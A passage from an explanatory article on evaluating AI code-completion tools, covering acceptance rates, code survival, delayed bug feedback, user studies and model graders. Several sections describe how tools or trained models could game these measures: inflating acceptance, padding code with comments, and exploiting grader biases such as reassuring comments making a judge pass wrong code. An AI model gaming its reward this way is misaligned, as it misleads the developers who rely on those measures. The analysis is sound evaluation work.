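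The same study sorted later changes by purpose. About 36% of the commits (recorded sets of changes) that altered lines written by agents fixed bugs, and 38% improved or extended the code. A measure that counts every change as a failure would often penalise a suggestion because the project's plans had changed.

Errors can survive as well, especially if nobody reads the code closely. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic code checkers on some 300,000 commits that AI tools had written or helped to write. Of the problems the researchers could track from these commits, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old, so older problems were about as likely to remain as newer ones. Most of the problems were matters of style and maintainability rather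 than bugs, and the study did not compare AI code with human code.

In a more serious case, the agent Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, `cache`, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later, so a retention check after five minutes would have counted the line as a success.

Similar survival rates can also hide different rates of repair. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared agents' and people's code in 182 projects. Agents' lines were changed or removed at a rate 11% higher than people's, but that difference could easily be due to chance. More of the agents' lines were still unchanged at the end (76% against 66%). However, programmers and agents made corrective changes to agents' lines at a rate 49% higher than to people's. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents'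 lines and 2.7% of people's. A company that looked only at survival would have rated the agents' code at least as highly as people's.

This excess of bug fixes is plausible but not settled, because it depends partly on how researchers decide which commits are bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and found that the excess depended on the classifier. Keyword rules agreed poorly with people's labels (0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while language models scored about 0.7. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and reported agreement of 0.94, but on only 100 commits labelled by one author.

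The same paper reports 88 versions of its survival analysis, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole contributions. Of the 22 versions that compared Devin's code with people's across projects, 15 showed Devin's being modified sooner when each line counted as independent evidence, but only 3 did when the researchers allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. A company that compares two autocomplete models by the survival of millions of characters could make the same mistake, because many of them come from the same few users and files.

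### Temporary code and late bugs

A retention measure can also fail to credit a useful suggestion. Suppose a programmer is looking for a bug in `median` and accepts a line that prints the list at each step. The output reveals the mistake, and the programmer deletes the line two minutes after accepting it. The line counts as retained if the check runs after 30 seconds, but as lost if it runs after five minutes.

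Training only on code that lasted can also leave out the steps that led to it. For its first next edit model, GitHub used pull requests, which are finished changes submitted for review. They don't show the intermediate versions, the order of the edits or the attempts that programmers abandoned. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often did nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and trained a better model on those. The recordings differed from the pull requests in several ways, so the inclusion of deleted code may explain only part of the improvement.

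The signal also arrives late. In *Will It Survive?*, the lines that were eventually modified lasted a median of 40 days, and only about a third of the modifications observed by the end of the study came in the first two weeks. Programmers edit completions much sooner on average, often within minutes, but bugs like Devin's undefined variable can take weeks to appear.

Cursor can retrain its model every two hours or less. If it waited 40 days for feedback, its current model could be about 500 versions ahead of the one that made the suggestions. Delayed feedback could still help choose a reward or test a model, but it is poorly suited to training that needs quick feedback on the current version.

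### What users report and what they achieve

The strongest evidence for the acceptance rate comes from GitHub's 2022 study. Ziegler and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 people using the preview version of Copilot and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs. The survey asked how much people agreed with 12 statements, such as that they completed tasks faster with Copilot or felt less frustrated. The researchers averaged the answers into a productivity score and compared it with dozens of measures from the logs. The correlations below cover nearly 1,800 people.

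| Measure | Correlation with reported productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions / suggestions shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds / suggestions shown | 0.23 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds / suggestions shown | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes / suggestions shown | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters / suggestions shown | 0.17 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds / accepted suggestions | 0.06 |
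| Unchanged after 10 minutes / accepted suggestions | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the productivity score, at 0.24, but only by a small margin. The survival measures that divide by suggestions shown came close, because they also rise when people accept more. The weakest measures divide by accepted suggestions, so they don't reflect how often the tool offers anything people want. Even the acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the productivity score (0.24² ≈ 0.058).

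The study did not test the number of retained characters, a measure GitHub later adopted. The closest measure it tested, accepted characters per suggestion shown, did worse than acceptance. This suggests users didn't judge the tool mainly by how much it wrote. The study is good evidence against judging a tool by the share of accepted text that people keep, but much weaker evidence for choosing acceptance over retained characters.

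Reported productivity is also a weak standard. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that people may enjoy a tool without finishing sooner, and they cite a trial with 25 participants in which survey answers did not correlate significantly with task times. People who like Copilot may also press Tab more often and rate it higher, even if it saves them no time. Only about 12% of the people Ziegler and colleagues contacted for their own survey gave usable responses, and those people may have been keener on Copilot than the rest.

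A more basic limit is that everyone used the same model. People who accepted more suggestions tended to feel more productive, but a company choosing between two models needs to know whether the one with the higher acceptance rate helps people more. Acceptance can also change when the model stays the same. Among users in the United States, the acceptance rate was 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% during typical working hours.

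*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared different models and measured how long people took to solve short programming tasks. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes each and worked with autocomplete, a chat assistant or no AI. Those without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Autocomplete acceptance rate | Helpfulness rating out of 10 | Time per task compared with no AI |
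|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |

Participants accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it lowest, yet they worked faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Choosing between those two by acceptance rate would have meant picking the model people worked more slowly with. But the times combine autocomplete and chat users, and only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could also be due to chance. The clearest comparison comes from chat users, who finished tasks about 23% faster with the larger CodeLlama model than with the smaller one (95% interval 3% to 39%). No condition led to significantly more completed tasks.

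Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the task times better than acceptance does. With only three models, though, the one with the slowest task times had a one-in-three chance of ranking last on survival by chance alone.

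The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance correlates with how people feel about a tool, and in the 2024 experiment acceptance and helpfulness ratings ranked the models in the same order. Neither study shows that acceptance correlates with the work people get done. The 2026 classroom experiment with planted errors measured correctness, but its estimate of the relation between pressing Tab and passing tests was too imprecise to settle the question.

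### Judging the suggestion itself

A company can avoid relying on users' behaviour by rewarding suggestions that pass an independent check. For a complete program, the check might be a set of tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, explains that testing is harder for completion because the output is often a fragment that cannot run alone. Developers instead compare the fragment with existing code or train a model to judge it.

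GitHub rewards ordinary completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. Quality includes writing valid code that follows the project's style, relevance means staying on task and respecting the surrounding code, and helpfulness means reducing manual effort and using current programming interfaces. The closing bracket in `median` would score well on quality and relevance but poorly on helpfulness, so this kind of reward can distinguish it from the six lines.

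GitHub grades next edit suggestions with a large reasoning model, using written criteria that the team regularly updates after studying bad outputs. The grader also assesses whether a change is easy to read on the screen. Because grading doesn't require a record of what the programmer wrote next, training can use a much wider range of code than labelled examples would allow. GitHub says this keeps the training focused on harder cases and stops the model from collapsing into simple ones.

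The explanation is plausible because a grader can score functions that the tool has never shown to anyone, which removes some of the bias in a log of displayed suggestions. But GitHub published no comparison of the variety or difficulty of suggestions with and without the grader.

A grader can also favour easy suggestions. The reward in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* is a pass or a fail. If such a grader checked only for mistakes, the prefix argument would apply to it as it does to people. Microsoft's grader also checks whether an edit is necessary and complete. Its engineers suspect that a grader with too many criteria may judge some of them poorly, so they added checks for specific faults and kept the main grader focused on common situations.

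Other errors push towards longer code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that language models judged code more favourably when it had longer variable names or comments asserting that it was correct. Names only two characters longer were enough to shift the judgements, and reassuring comments could make a judge pass code it had previously recognised as wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also warns that a judge may treat longer explanations and comments as a sign of rigour. A model trained against such a judge could learn to write more comments. This would fit GitHub's comment-heavy completions, although GitHub doesn't report their cause.

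How well a grader agrees with people also depends on the task. JetBrains had people label the usefulness of completions, and Pavlichenko and colleagues compared those labels with automatic scores. For completions of several lines, a language model's agreement with people was 0.50, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple rule reached 0.61. It counts the completion's lines from the top until one doesn't closely match any line in the original code. For single lines, both scored 0.57. The rule needs the original code, so it can't score suggestions for code that nobody has written yet.

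An imperfect grader can still be useful. JetBrains' model sometimes filled an empty function with a single line that raises a "not implemented" error, which is valid code but doesn't implement the function. It also wrote verbose code that was hard to read. JetBrains later trained the model on a language model's scores to correct both faults. This training made completions more compact and closer to the original code, so the grader did not simply reward short or long text.

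Microsoft uses the same grader to filter training examples and to score the model's output. This keeps the standard consistent, but if the grader misses a fault, examples with that fault can enter the training data, and training can then reward the model for repeating it. User behaviour is a separate check, because programmers may reject or delete suggestions that the grader consistently approves.

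### Several measures at once

A trick that raises one measure often makes another worse, so a company can make such tricks less attractive by tracking several measures together.

| Change to the tool | What improves | What is likely to get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cut suggestions into small pieces | Acceptance rate | Retained characters per suggestion shown |
| Hide every doubtful suggestion | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions per user |
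| Show suggestions at every pause | Accepted suggestions per user | Acceptance rate and dismissals |
| Add needless comments | Retained characters | Acceptance rate and response time |

The protection depends on how the company combines the measures. If it adds them into one score, a large gain in one can offset a loss in another. Suppose a new model raises retained characters by 20% by adding comments and lowers the acceptance rate by 5%. With equal weights, the total still improves. Microsoft instead sets a target for each test and treats other measures as guardrails. A model must meet its target without a statistically significant loss on any guardrail, so extra characters can't make up for a clear fall in acceptance.

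These tests can still miss small losses that add up. If each of ten releases reduced accepted suggestions by 2%, too little for most of the tests to detect, the total loss would be about 18%. Microsoft recognises that failing to detect a loss doesn't prove there is none. It also considers how uncertain the results are and may delay a release if they can't rule out unacceptable harm.

Testing many models creates the opposite risk, that one looks better by luck. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidates for next edit suggestions in the summer of 2025 before finding one it wanted to release. If a company ran randomised tests of thirty models no better than its current one, there would be about an even chance that at least one showed a statistically significant gain on a given measure. Microsoft doesn't adjust its significance levels for the number of candidates, but it uses a new random sample of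 users for each test and doesn't rely on a single favourable result.

Some changes improve every measure in the table without helping programmers much. For example, long boilerplate that people readily accept and never edit raises acceptance and retained characters, and nobody has reason to dismiss it. But the programmer gains little if the editor could have inserted the same text from a template. To detect this, a company would have to measure how long people take to finish their work, which is much slower and more expensive than counting characters.

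People trying the tool may also notice faults that the measures miss. During internal testing, Microsoft found that the model sometimes wrote the right code in the wrong place. For example, a programmer might add a password field after the email field in several parts of a file, but the model would keep inserting it before the email field. The problem had not shown up in the offline benchmarks or the tests on users. Microsoft has since added cases from such failures to a 19-example test that it runs on new versions before the larger evaluations.
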